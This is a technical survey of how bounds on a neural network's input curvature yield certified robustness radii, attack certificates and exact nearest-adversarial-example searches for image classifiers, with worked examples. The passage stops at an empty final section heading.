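# Using the curvature of neural networks to certify and improve adversarial robustness

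## Margins, gradients and curvature: the background

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Those working on robustness try either to make such examples rarer or to prove that none exists near a given image. One approach uses the network's curvature, which is how fast its gradient changes as the input changes. With a proven upper limit on the curvature, researchers can use the gradient at one input to guarantee that the network's answer stays the same for every input within some distance of it.

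### Adversarial examples and the margin

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace research on adversarial robustness to two independent findings. Battista Biggio and coauthors, approaching it as a security question, showed that an attacker can evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time by solving a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and coauthors found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. Adversarial perturbations rarely arise by chance unless they are large, so testing a network on noisy images reveals little about its worst case. They can also work in the physical world. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, cite adversarial images that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, and the possibility that a vehicle could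 misclassify a stop sign with stickers on it as a different sign.

A proof of robustness must specify which perturbations count as small. Usually these are the perturbations δ whose norm is at most some radius, so that the inputs x + δ form a ball around the input x. In the l2 norm, the size of δ is its Euclidean length. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box and an attacker may shift every pixel a little at once. The choice of norm matters a good deal in high dimensions. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and the corners of an l-infinity box in that many dimensions lie about 55 times as far from the centre as its faces do. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a guarantee of l2 radius 36/255 (a common test size) therefore covers an l-infinity box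 of only about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level per pixel. Most curvature certificates are for the l2 norm, where the relevant bound is on eigenvalues.

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x and one rival class, the margin F(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The correct class outscores the rival where F is positive, and the points where F is zero form the decision boundary between the two classes. A ten-class problem has nine margins at each input, and the nearest boundary determines how robust the prediction is. Some papers define the margin with the opposite sign, so a negative value means the correct class scores higher.

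### From the gradient to a limit on curvature

The input gradient is the vector of first derivatives of F with respect to the input. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the network's weights.) The input gradient points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its norm at the input x, G, is the slope in that direction. If F were linear, the boundary would lie exactly F/G away from x. But networks are not linear, and the gradient at x gives the slope only at x. F can be almost flat there and fall steeply a short distance away.

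The older remedy is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast F can change anywhere: |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs. No perturbation shorter than F(x)/L can then change the prediction. This bound is simple and sound, but L must cover the steepest point in the whole input space, and the calculation doesn't use the slope at x.

The input Hessian H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the input. For a unit vector v, vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope of F changes at x along a straight line in the direction v. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions, and the curvature in any other direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. A defender has to worry about negative curvature, because F then falls faster than the linear approximation given by its gradient at x.

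The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a unit vector. For a symmetric matrix such as H, in the l2 norm, it equals the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The curvature constant K is an upper bound on how fast the input gradient can change: ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs. Where second derivatives exist, K also bounds the operator norm of H, and so the absolute value of every eigenvalue. Singla and Feizi use a lower bound m on the smallest eigenvalue and an upper bound M on the largest, and K is then the larger of |m| and |M|. A ReLU network generally has no finite K, because the ReLU function has a kink at zero that makes the network's gradient jump.

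Suppose that K is known, and follow a straight path away from x. F starts out falling no faster than G, and after a distance s the rate of fall can have grown by at most Ks. Adding up these rates over a path of length r gives

F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − Gr − ½Kr²

for every perturbation δ of length r. The Lipschitz constant gives F(x) − Lr instead. Close to x the curvature bound is the better one whenever G is smaller than L. Far enough away the squared term takes over and the Lipschitz bound wins.

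The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that many networks use as their activation function, shows both cases in one variable. Its slope is largest at zero, where it equals 1, so L = 1. Its second derivative never exceeds 4/(3√3) in size, so K is about 0.77. Suppose tanh is the margin F, with the boundary at zero. At x = 2 the margin is 0.964 and the slope is only 0.071. The Lipschitz constant certifies a distance of 0.964. Under the curvature bound, F falls by at most 0.071r + 0.385r² over a distance r, which certifies a distance of about 1.49. The true distance is 2. At x = 0.1 the slope is 0.99, already close to its maximum, and the curvature bound certifies slightly less than the Lipschitz constant does (0.0970 against 0.0997). The curvature bound is an improvement at inputs where the local slope is well below the worst slope elsewhere.

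Both constants in this example are global, meaning they hold for every pair of inputs. A local bound holds only in a region around one input, and an anchored bound holds only for changes measured from that input. Either can be much smaller than a global bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) introduced the anchored version and reported that the anchored Lipschitz constant of tanh at x = 2 is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

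### Reachability analysis and robustness certification

Control engineers need bounds of the same kind for reachability analysis, which means finding all the outputs a network can produce when its input ranges over a given set. Computing this set of outputs exactly is generally intractable, so the usual aim is to find a larger set that provably contains it. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, construct a larger set with flat sides. They pick a direction in the output space, prove an upper limit on how far the outputs extend in that direction, and repeat this for other directions until the limits enclose a region. When a limit is too loose, they split the input set into pieces and bound the outputs for each piece separately, a procedure called branch and bound.

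A typical use is to check a controller. In one test, a small tanh network steers a simulated quadrotor with six state variables past two spherical obstacles. If the regions enclosing the quadrotor's possible states miss the obstacles at all ten time steps, the flight is safe from every starting point in the initial set. A bound that uses the gradient and a limit on the Hessian verified that the flight was safe, while an earlier method that relied on Lipschitz constants alone exceeded its memory limit.

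In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) place the two methods in a hierarchy and add a third. The first uses the function's value and L, and the second uses the value, the gradient and K. The third uses the value, the gradient and the Hessian at the centre of the set, plus a limit on how fast the Hessian can change. On the quadrotor problem, the third method reduced the number of pieces from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. With a tolerance ten times finer, the number of pieces still fell by almost three quarters, but the running time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each piece takes longer to bound.

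Certifying a classifier is a case of the same problem. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) reduce certification to it by showing that, up to a numerical tolerance, no input in a set changes the predicted class if and only if the largest lead any rival class attains on the set is at most zero. Both tasks therefore require an upper bound on a function over a set of inputs, and for certification that function is −F.

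In practice, a reachability analyst starts with a set of inputs and wants the outputs, while someone certifying a prediction often wants the size of the set, meaning the largest ball on which F provably stays positive. Brau and colleagues use "verification" for checking a radius fixed in advance and "certification" for returning a radius, and they note that repeated verification at different radii can in principle yield a certificate. The two settings also differ in input dimension. Halving a box once along each axis gives 64 pieces for the quadrotor but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so exhaustive input splitting, which tightens loose bounds in control problems, is infeasible for images.

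The quadrotor analysis takes its controller as given, whereas someone defending a classifier has the advantage of being able to retrain it. Adding K to the training loss can produce a network that is easier to certify. Singla and Feizi do this, as do Entesari and colleagues. The bound must then also be differentiable in the weights and fast enough to recompute throughout training.

### Adversarial training and two kinds of accuracy

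Adversarial training is the standard defence without a guarantee. At each step, the training program perturbs the inputs within a set distance to raise the loss (the error measure that training minimises) as much as it can, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is intractable, so the program uses the worst one its attack finds. As Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting network may be very robust, but the procedure doesn't prove that it is.

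Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. It is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. It is a lower limit, because a failed proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both. Because of these limits, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard attack, can never be lower than its certified accuracy.

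The upper and lower limits on robust accuracy can be close. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty, and it classified 56.19% of unperturbed test images correctly. For l2 perturbations of up to 36/255, its true robust accuracy lies between 47.16%, its certified accuracy, and 48.46%, its accuracy under projected gradient descent, a common attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient.

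They can also be far apart, and an attack figure on its own deserves some suspicion, partly because of gradient masking, in which a network misleads gradient-based attacks and so looks more robust than it is. Singla and Feizi note that attacks tailored to each defence broke most of the empirical defences presented at one leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The term "robust accuracy" is also used inconsistently. Brau and colleagues use it for the true share, which nobody can usually compute, while *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share that a verifier has proved.

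A prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### Proven curvature and measured curvature

Singla and Feizi published a curvature-based robustness certificate in 2020. Sharifi and Fazlyab cite them in a paper first posted in June 2024 and reuse their expression for the Hessian of a network. That paper ends with the remark that curvature information could also serve problems "beyond reachability analysis, such as adversarial robustness". A day later, Sharifi and Fazlyab posted their own paper on robustness with Taha Entesari.

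The inequality behind the certificate already appears in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, where Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a robustness guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers from the margin, the gradient and the largest Hessian norm in a region around the input. Apart from the restriction to a region, their radius is the one that Entesari and colleagues derived in closed form six years later. They had no way to bound the largest Hessian norm, so they estimated it by computing the norm at sampled points and extrapolating with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The radius computed from this estimate is not guaranteed, because the curvature may be higher at a point the sample missed, which would make the radius too large.

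The results were mixed. On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR images, the curvature-based estimate was larger than the Lipschitz-based one for 82% of images when the rival was the second-placed class, with averages of 0.026 and 0.024 respectively. When the rival was chosen at random, it was larger for only 24%. All the averages were smaller than the perturbations that a strong attack needed, as valid lower limits would be, but this consistency check does not make the estimates certificates.

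Singla and Feizi derived a computable upper bound on the curvature of a deep network that holds at every input. Entesari and Fazlyab credit them with being the first to address this problem. The bound may be far above the network's actual curvature, and Singla and Feizi warn that the certificate is then vacuous. This is especially likely for deep networks trained without a curvature penalty. A network can therefore have low curvature and still receive a certified radius close to zero.

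A second family of methods uses measured curvature to improve robustness without proving it. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input (rather than the weights), so that the network behaves almost linearly near the data. They penalised this curvature and obtained robustness on a par with adversarial training. Such a penalty acts on curvature estimated at the training inputs. It can greatly reduce curvature in practice, but it does not bound the curvature a short distance away or at new inputs, so evidence of robustness has to come from testing the network with attacks.

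## How to turn a curvature bound into a certified radius

The margin F, the gradient norm G at the input, and a curvature constant K are enough to certify a prediction against one rival class. Once K is known, the quadratic formula gives the certified radius. Finding K for a whole network is a separate and harder problem.

### Deriving the radius

The curvature bound on F from the background section has a short proof. Let δ be a perturbation and follow the straight line from x to x + δ. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the change in F exactly:

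F(x + δ) = F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ + ∫₀¹ (∇F(x + tδ) − ∇F(x))·δ dt.

The first two terms on the right are the linear approximation, and the integral is its error. A dot product can never be more negative than minus the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so ∇F(x)·δ is at least −G‖δ‖. After a fraction t of the path, the gradient has changed by at most Kt‖δ‖, so the integrand is at least −Kt‖δ‖². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

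F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − G‖δ‖ − (K/2)‖δ‖².

Entesari and colleagues derive the inequality this way. Their argument uses only first derivatives, so, unlike the earlier proof by Weng and colleagues, it also covers activation functions such as the ELU, which has no second derivative at zero.

The right-hand side depends only on the length r of the perturbation, and it decreases as r grows. It therefore stays positive until r reaches the one positive root of (K/2)r² + Gr − F = 0, which is

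r = (−G + √(G² + 2KF)) / K.

No perturbation shorter than this radius can bring the margin down to zero. The radius also equals 2F / (G + √(G² + 2KF)). This second form is less prone to rounding error when K is small, because the first subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the result by a tiny one.

No formula that uses only F, G and K can certify a radius larger than r. Suppose the margin falls from x in one direction with initial slope G, steepens at the constant rate K, and doesn't change in perpendicular directions. This margin satisfies every assumption and reaches zero at distance r from x. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network, which Singla and Feizi obtain by searching numerically for the nearest point on the decision boundary.

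Multiplying all the scores of a network by ten multiplies F, G and K by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. A small K alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because scaling down the scores also shrinks K. The radius depends on F/G, the distance at which the linear approximation reaches zero, and on K/G. Curvature cuts the certified radius to half of F/G when KF/G² equals 4. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) introduced normalised curvature, a measured counterpart of K/G that divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm. Unlike unnormalised curvature, it was stable between training and test samples.

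Sometimes K holds only within a distance R of the input, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) certifies the smaller of R and F/(G + ½R·K_R), where K_R is the largest Hessian norm within distance R, and chooses R to maximize this radius. Increasing R raises the limit on the radius but may also raise K_R. If K_R is the same for every R, the best choice gives the closed-form radius above.

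### Several rival classes and other norms

Each rival class has its own F, G and K. The certified radius of the prediction is the smallest of the radii against the individual rivals, and the second-placed class does not always give the smallest. Suppose K = 2 for two rivals. The rival closer in score has F = 1 and G = 2, which gives a radius of 0.41. The other has F = 2 and G = 6, which gives a radius of 0.32.

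Mustafa and colleagues point out that the relevant curvature is that of the margin, which may be much smaller than that of the individual scores. If two scores bend in the same way, the bending cancels in their difference, but separate bounds on each score don't account for this. Bounding the whole vector of scores also makes the certificate looser. For such a bound, Brau and colleagues give the Lipschitz radius as F/(L√2), with the factor √2 because one score can fall while the other rises. The same factor applies to a curvature constant for the whole vector. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz certificates to networks with a billion parameters, also takes the minimum over rival classes.

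The derivation also works when we measure perturbations in another lp norm, and the formula for r stays the same. We must then measure gradients in the dual norm lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, because the dual norm of the gradient is the most that the linear approximation can change per unit of perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual. For l-infinity perturbations the dual is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and for l1 perturbations it is the l-infinity norm, the largest absolute value. Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, G becomes ‖∇F(x)‖q, and K must satisfy ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖q ≤ K‖x − y‖p.

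The theorem of Weng and colleagues, as printed, has the p-norm of the gradient where their proof uses the q-norm. This did not affect their experiments, which were all in l2, but a certifier who used the printed version for l-infinity perturbations could claim a radius thousands of times too large. For example, if every entry of the gradient at a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01 in size, the gradient's l-infinity norm is 0.01 and its l1 norm is about 31. This example also suggests why curvature certificates do poorly in the l-infinity norm.

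### When the curvature radius beats the Lipschitz radius

The Lipschitz radius against one rival is F/L. The curvature radius is at least as large exactly when the curvature bound is still non-negative at that distance:

F − G(F/L) − (K/2)(F/L)² ≥ 0.

Dividing by F and rearranging gives the break-even condition

K ≤ 2L(L − G)/F.

Take F = 2, G = 1 and L = 4. The Lipschitz radius is 0.5 and the break-even curvature is 12.

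| Curvature constant K | Curvature radius | Lipschitz radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When K is large, a loose bound shrinks the curvature radius less than it would shrink the Lipschitz radius. The curvature radius is then close to √(2F/K), so a bound on K that is a hundred times too large makes the radius about ten times too small. The same error in L makes the Lipschitz radius a hundred times too small.

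The break-even curvature is high when the margin is small and the local slope is well below L. The sampled estimates by Weng and colleagues fit this only in part. As expected, curvature did much better against the second-placed class, where the margin is smallest, than against a randomly chosen one. But against the lowest-scoring class it gave the larger estimate for 46% of images, almost twice the share for a random class. If only margins mattered, curvature would do worst against the lowest-scoring class, so differences in slope or sampling errors probably mattered too.

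The condition is a little weaker with several rivals. Each rival's curvature bound needs to stay non-negative only up to the smallest Lipschitz radius among them, so a distant rival may have a larger K. Entesari and colleagues found that a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with their curvature penalty met the condition at every test point. This case favours curvature because the training directly reduced K.

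A certifier can combine both constants. At a distance s from x, F can fall at a rate of at most G + Ks and at most L, so the smaller bound applies. In the example with K = 12, this bound starts at 1 and reaches 4 at a distance of 0.25, by which point F has lost at most 0.625. At rate 4, losing the remaining 1.375 takes another 0.34. The combined radius is therefore 0.59, compared with the 0.5 certified using either constant alone.

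### A classifier without curvature can still be fragile

As K approaches zero, the radius approaches F/G, which for a linear classifier is the true distance to the boundary. If F is 0.1 and G is 10, that distance is 0.01, and reducing the curvature further cannot increase it. Low curvature makes the gradient at x a reliable guide to how the classifier behaves nearby, but the boundary may still be very close.

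*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) centres its explanation on this situation. If a linear score w·x has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The perturbation's l-infinity norm is ε for any n, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. The dual norm of the gradient is mn, so the certified radius is F/(mn).

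They tried this on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images. With ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. For a linear model, the perturbation is provably the worst one in the box, so the result does not depend on curvature.

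Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. They observed that common architectures are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their evidence was the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient and would be optimal if the loss were linear. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a maxout network, a type of piecewise linear network, to 89.4% on MNIST. They suggested that more nonlinear models might resist such attacks better.

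Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind this proposal, that the network is linear around an image. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, and their algorithm finds every point where a given line passes from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its adversarial version, made with the fast gradient sign method, crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average, which counts against a weaker form of the explanation in which the gradients only need to be similar.

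These tests count against linearity as the explanation of adversarial examples in deep image classifiers like the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks examined. They don't affect the argument about linear classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in input space, but they left open whether this greater linearity causes the robustness.

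Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue against the proposal that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since in their analysis a more linear loss is more robust. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two analyses vary different quantities. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fix the margin and the gradient and vary the curvature, so more curvature in the harmful direction can only bring the boundary closer. The calculation for linear classifiers keeps the curvature at zero and lets the gradient grow with the number of inputs, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves remark that larger gradients reduce robustness in their bounds.

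Zero curvature is not a sensible goal because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a linear model cannot be constant near each training point and also give different outputs at different training points. A margin that is flat around the data and falls between the classes has to curve somewhere. The radius r is larger when F is large, G is small, and K is small enough that G remains informative some distance from the input. Penalising K alone during training may leave G large.

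Researchers have not settled on linearity as the cause of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists it as one theory among several and instead attributes them to the high dimension of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs that a network classifies as instances of a concept. Researchers also still study linear classifiers in their own right, for example in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025).

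### Only downward curvature counts

The constant K limits curvature of both signs, but only downward curvature can reduce robustness. If the lower bound m on the eigenvalues of the input Hessian is negative, |m| can therefore replace K in the certified radius. In the example with F = 2 and G = 1, if the eigenvalues lie between −2 and 20, replacing K = 20 with |m| = 2 increases the certified radius from 0.4 to 1.0.

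Singla and Feizi use this asymmetry when they look for the worst perturbation within a given distance, since their condition for solving that problem involves only m. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use it, but with the sign reversed because they study the loss, which rises as the margin falls. Their lower estimate of the distance to misclassification has the same form as r, with the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian in place of K. It is only an estimate because it assumes the loss is quadratic near the input.

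Their measurements also help show how pessimistic the formula is. It assumes that the direction of steepest descent is also the direction of strongest harmful curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 for the same network after further training on adversarial examples. For two random directions it would be about 0.02. The assumption is therefore nearly true for the more robust network at the test images.

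If F has no downward curvature, it is convex, and its tangent plane at x lies on or below it everywhere. The linear approximation is then a lower bound on F at every distance, so F/G is a certified radius and K is not needed. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) builds classifiers around this fact. The certificate works for one class only, because swapping the two classes reverses the sign of F and turns upward curvature into downward curvature.

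That is enough when attackers want only one kind of misclassification. Pfrommer (2023), a shorter account of the work under the same title, gives the example of a spam filter. Phishers want the filter to accept their emails as harmless, but nobody tries to have a harmless email marked as spam. Malware and fraud detection have the same structure. The class that needs protection, such as spam, is called the sensitive class.

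A feature-convex network has two parts. The second part, g, is a ReLU network whose weights are non-negative after the first layer, apart from direct connections from its input, which may have either sign. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying a ReLU both preserve convexity, so g is convex. Its kinks, which rule out a finite K, do no harm because they all bend upwards. With g alone, the inputs assigned to the other class would have to form a convex set, which is restrictive. The first part is therefore a simple feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant. For the hardest task φ(x) was the pair (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the dataset, and its Lipschitz constant in l2 is at most √2. The certified radius is

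r = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

with the dual norm in the denominator. This is F/G, measured after the feature map and divided by the most that the map can stretch a perturbation. The network also trained with a penalty on the gradient, since a small G is now all that matters apart from the margin.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the design on four two-class problems: MNIST 3s against 8s, a malware dataset, two kinds of shirt, and the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. For l1 perturbations, its certified radii matched or exceeded those of every competing method. For l2 and l-infinity perturbations, they were comparable to the radii from methods designed for one norm, but not the best. They attribute the l1 results to the dual norm of the gradient, which for l1 perturbations is the gradient's largest single entry. That entry tends to shrink as images get bigger and the classifier relies less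 on any one pixel.

Computing a certificate took one forward and one backward pass, about 0.002 seconds for a cat or dog image. Randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, took almost 6 seconds. In the malware data, each input number represents one byte of the file, so an l1 radius of r means an attacker cannot hide the malware by rewriting up to r bytes. The designers caution that this guarantee is mostly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions changes many bytes at once.

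The main weakness of such networks is that they are hard to train well. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some convex ReLU network without a feature map classifies every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly, but the one they trained reached 73.4% accuracy on those images. They pose how to train a perfect one as an open problem.

### Proving that an attack exists

K also limits how quickly a falling margin can level off. Move from x in the direction of steepest descent. After a distance s, F is still falling at a rate of at least G − Ks, so after a step of length r

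F(x − r∇F(x)/G) ≤ F(x) − Gr + (K/2)r².

The right-hand side is lowest at r = G/K, where the guaranteed fall is G²/(2K). If this is at least F, which means

2KF ≤ G²,

then the margin must reach zero no further away than

r = (G − √(G² − 2KF)) / K.

Entesari and colleagues introduced this distance as an attack certificate. When 2KF equals G², the bound guarantees only a tie between the two classes. The certificate also gives the perturbation that achieves it, which is a step of that length against the gradient. For a norm other than l2, the step follows the direction that lowers the linear approximation most. With several rival classes, only one needs to satisfy the condition, and the attack certificate is the smallest distance among those that do. The correct class then scores below at least one rival, even if a third class has the highest score.

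If F = 0.2, G = 1 and K = 2, then 2KF = 0.8, which is less than G² = 1, so an attack certificate exists. The certified radius is 0.171 and the attack distance is 0.276, so the distance to the nearest point where the margin vanishes lies between these values. The linear approximation of that distance is 0.2. If F = 2 and G and K are unchanged, then 2KF = 8, which is greater than G², so there is no attack certificate, but the certified radius is still defined and equals 1.0. Whenever both distances exist for a rival, the attack distance is at most about 2.4 times the certified radius.

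The condition describes an input where the gradient is large compared with the margin and changes little on the way to the boundary. Such inputs can exist before any training. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The output has magnitude about 1, and with high probability one gradient step of length about 1 flips its sign. For an input with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, that step is less than a fiftieth of the input's length.

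Entesari and colleagues computed attack certificates for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network from the background section. Of the 10,000 test images, 808 received one, and for 645 of these the distance was at most 36/255. Those 645 images are not robust at that radius, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%, the clean accuracy of 56.19% minus 6.45 points. Since 47.16% of the images are certified robust, 258 correctly classified images are left without a proof either way.

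However, projected gradient descent had already found adversarial examples for 773 images, which gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46% on robust accuracy. An adversarial example proves vulnerability as well as a certificate does, and in this experiment the certificates did not lower the limit. Entesari and colleagues correctly argue that images with an attack certificate no longer need to be attacked, but attacking an image with a single gradient step takes little compute.

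Attack certificates were even rarer on a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Of the roughly 5,000 test images it classified correctly, only about 150 (3%) received one, all at distances below 0.07. The gradient norm of a margin in such a network is at most √2, so an image can meet the condition only if its margin is at most 1/K.

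## How to find the nearest adversarial example when curvature is bounded

The closed-form radius uses the gradient only at the input. One can often prove a larger radius from the same curvature bound, and sometimes the exact distance to the decision boundary, by also evaluating the gradient at other points. Singla and Feizi's search for the nearest boundary point does this, then tests the point it finds. If the point passes, no boundary point is closer.

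### Making the search convex

The problem is to minimise ½‖z − x‖² over all points z with F(z) = 0. Squaring and halving the distance simplifies the derivatives without changing which point is nearest. The constraint makes the problem difficult because the boundary of a deep network can have a complicated shape, so an algorithm may find a point on it that is not the nearest. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) discusses why DeepFool, a standard attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps towards the estimated boundary, can do this.

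Singla and Feizi remove the constraint and add a multiple of the margin to the objective. For a number η, called the multiplier, define

d(η) = the minimum over all z of ½‖z − x‖² + ηF(z).

On the boundary, F is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance. Its minimum over all points, d(η), cannot exceed its minimum over boundary points, so d(η) ≤ ½D² for every η, where D is the distance to the boundary. Therefore √(2d(η)) is a certified radius whenever d(η) is positive. The dual problem maximizes d(η) over η, which gives the best certificate of this kind.

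This argument needs the true minimum over z. A local minimum could lie above it, and the certified radius would then be too large. The curvature bound removes this danger. The matrix of second derivatives of the expression is I + η∇²F, with eigenvalues 1 + ηλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Suppose that every λ lies between a negative number m and a positive number M. Then 1 + ηλ is never negative as long as

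−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m.

In this range the expression is convex, because the squared distance curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction, which outweighs any downward curvature in ηF. Every local minimum is therefore global, and gradient descent can find it.

For a correctly classified input, only the upper limit on η matters, so the search depends on m and not on M. The slope of d at η equals the value of F at the minimising point. At η = 0 that point is x itself, where F is positive, so d increases from zero as η becomes positive. Since d is also concave, its maximum lies at a positive η.

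The algorithm also uses the slope of d to decide whether to raise or lower η. It starts with η in the middle of the permitted range and takes up to 20 gradient steps in z. If F is still positive at the resulting point, it raises η; otherwise it lowers η, halving the remaining range each time. It stops after at most 30 rounds, or 600 gradient steps in total.

### The exactness test

Let z* be the minimising point for the best permitted η. If F(z*) = 0, the margin term vanishes and d(η) = ½‖z* − x‖². Since d(η) is at most ½D², z* is at most D from x. It is also at least D from x because it is a boundary point, so its distance is exactly D. Therefore z* is a nearest adversarial example for that rival class, although strictly the scores are tied at z* and an arbitrarily small further step changes the answer.

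If the curvature bound is too loose, η reaches its upper limit while F(z*) is still positive. The test then fails, but √(2d(η)) remains a valid certificate. Singla and Feizi define their Curvature-based Robustness Certificate (CRC) as the distance from x to z*. This distance equals √(2d(η)) when the test passes but is smaller when it fails, because d(η) then also includes the positive term ηF(z*), so √(2d(η)) is the better certificate.

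The margin F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂²/4 shows the difference, with the origin as the input to certify. At the origin, F = 1, G = 1, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and −0.5. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 1. The closed form with K = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.828, because all the curvature here is perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent.

For the dual, the expression to minimise is

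½(x₁² + x₂²) + η(1 − x₁ − x₂²/4).

The objective is convex for η up to 2, and strictly inside that range its minimum is at x₁ = η, x₂ = 0. The minimum value is d(η) = η − ½η², which is largest at η = 1, with value ½. The certified radius is therefore √(2 × ½) = 1. The minimising point is (1, 0), where F is zero, so the test passes.

Now suppose the certifier can prove only that the eigenvalues are at least −4. Then η can be at most 0.25, and d(0.25) = 0.21875, which proves a radius of 0.661. F is still 0.75 at the minimising point (0.25, 0), so the test fails.

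| Proven lower bound m | Largest permitted η | Radius from the dual value | Distance to z* (CRC) | Closed-form radius with K = \|m\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.828 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.732 |
| −4 | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −100 | 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.01 | 0.132 |

With m = −4, the distance to z* is only half the closed-form radius, so reporting it would give a weaker certificate than the closed form, which needs no search. The dual value is never smaller than the closed-form radius. Replacing F in the dual with the quadratic lower bound behind the closed form gives exactly that radius, and because F is nowhere below the bound, using F itself can't give a smaller value.

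The example also shows that a bound can be somewhat loose at no cost. With m = −1, which overstates the downward curvature by a factor of two, the search still finds the exact distance. In general, at a nearest boundary point z* the displacement z* − x equals −η∇F(z*), so the multiplier needed is D divided by the slope of the margin at z*. This multiplier is within the permitted range if

|m| · D ≤ ‖∇F(z*)‖.

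The test can thus succeed when the boundary is close, when the margin is steep where it reaches zero, or when |m| is small.

If gradient descent stops before reaching the minimum over z, the value it returns is slightly above d(η), and the radius is no longer strictly proved. Subtracting the squared norm of the remaining gradient, divided by 2(1 − η|m|), gives a valid lower bound on d(η). The denominator is zero at the largest allowed η, so a careful implementation would keep η slightly below this limit. In the example with m = −4, using η = 0.24 instead of 0.25 lowers the radius only from 0.661 to 0.650.

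### The worst perturbation in a fixed ball

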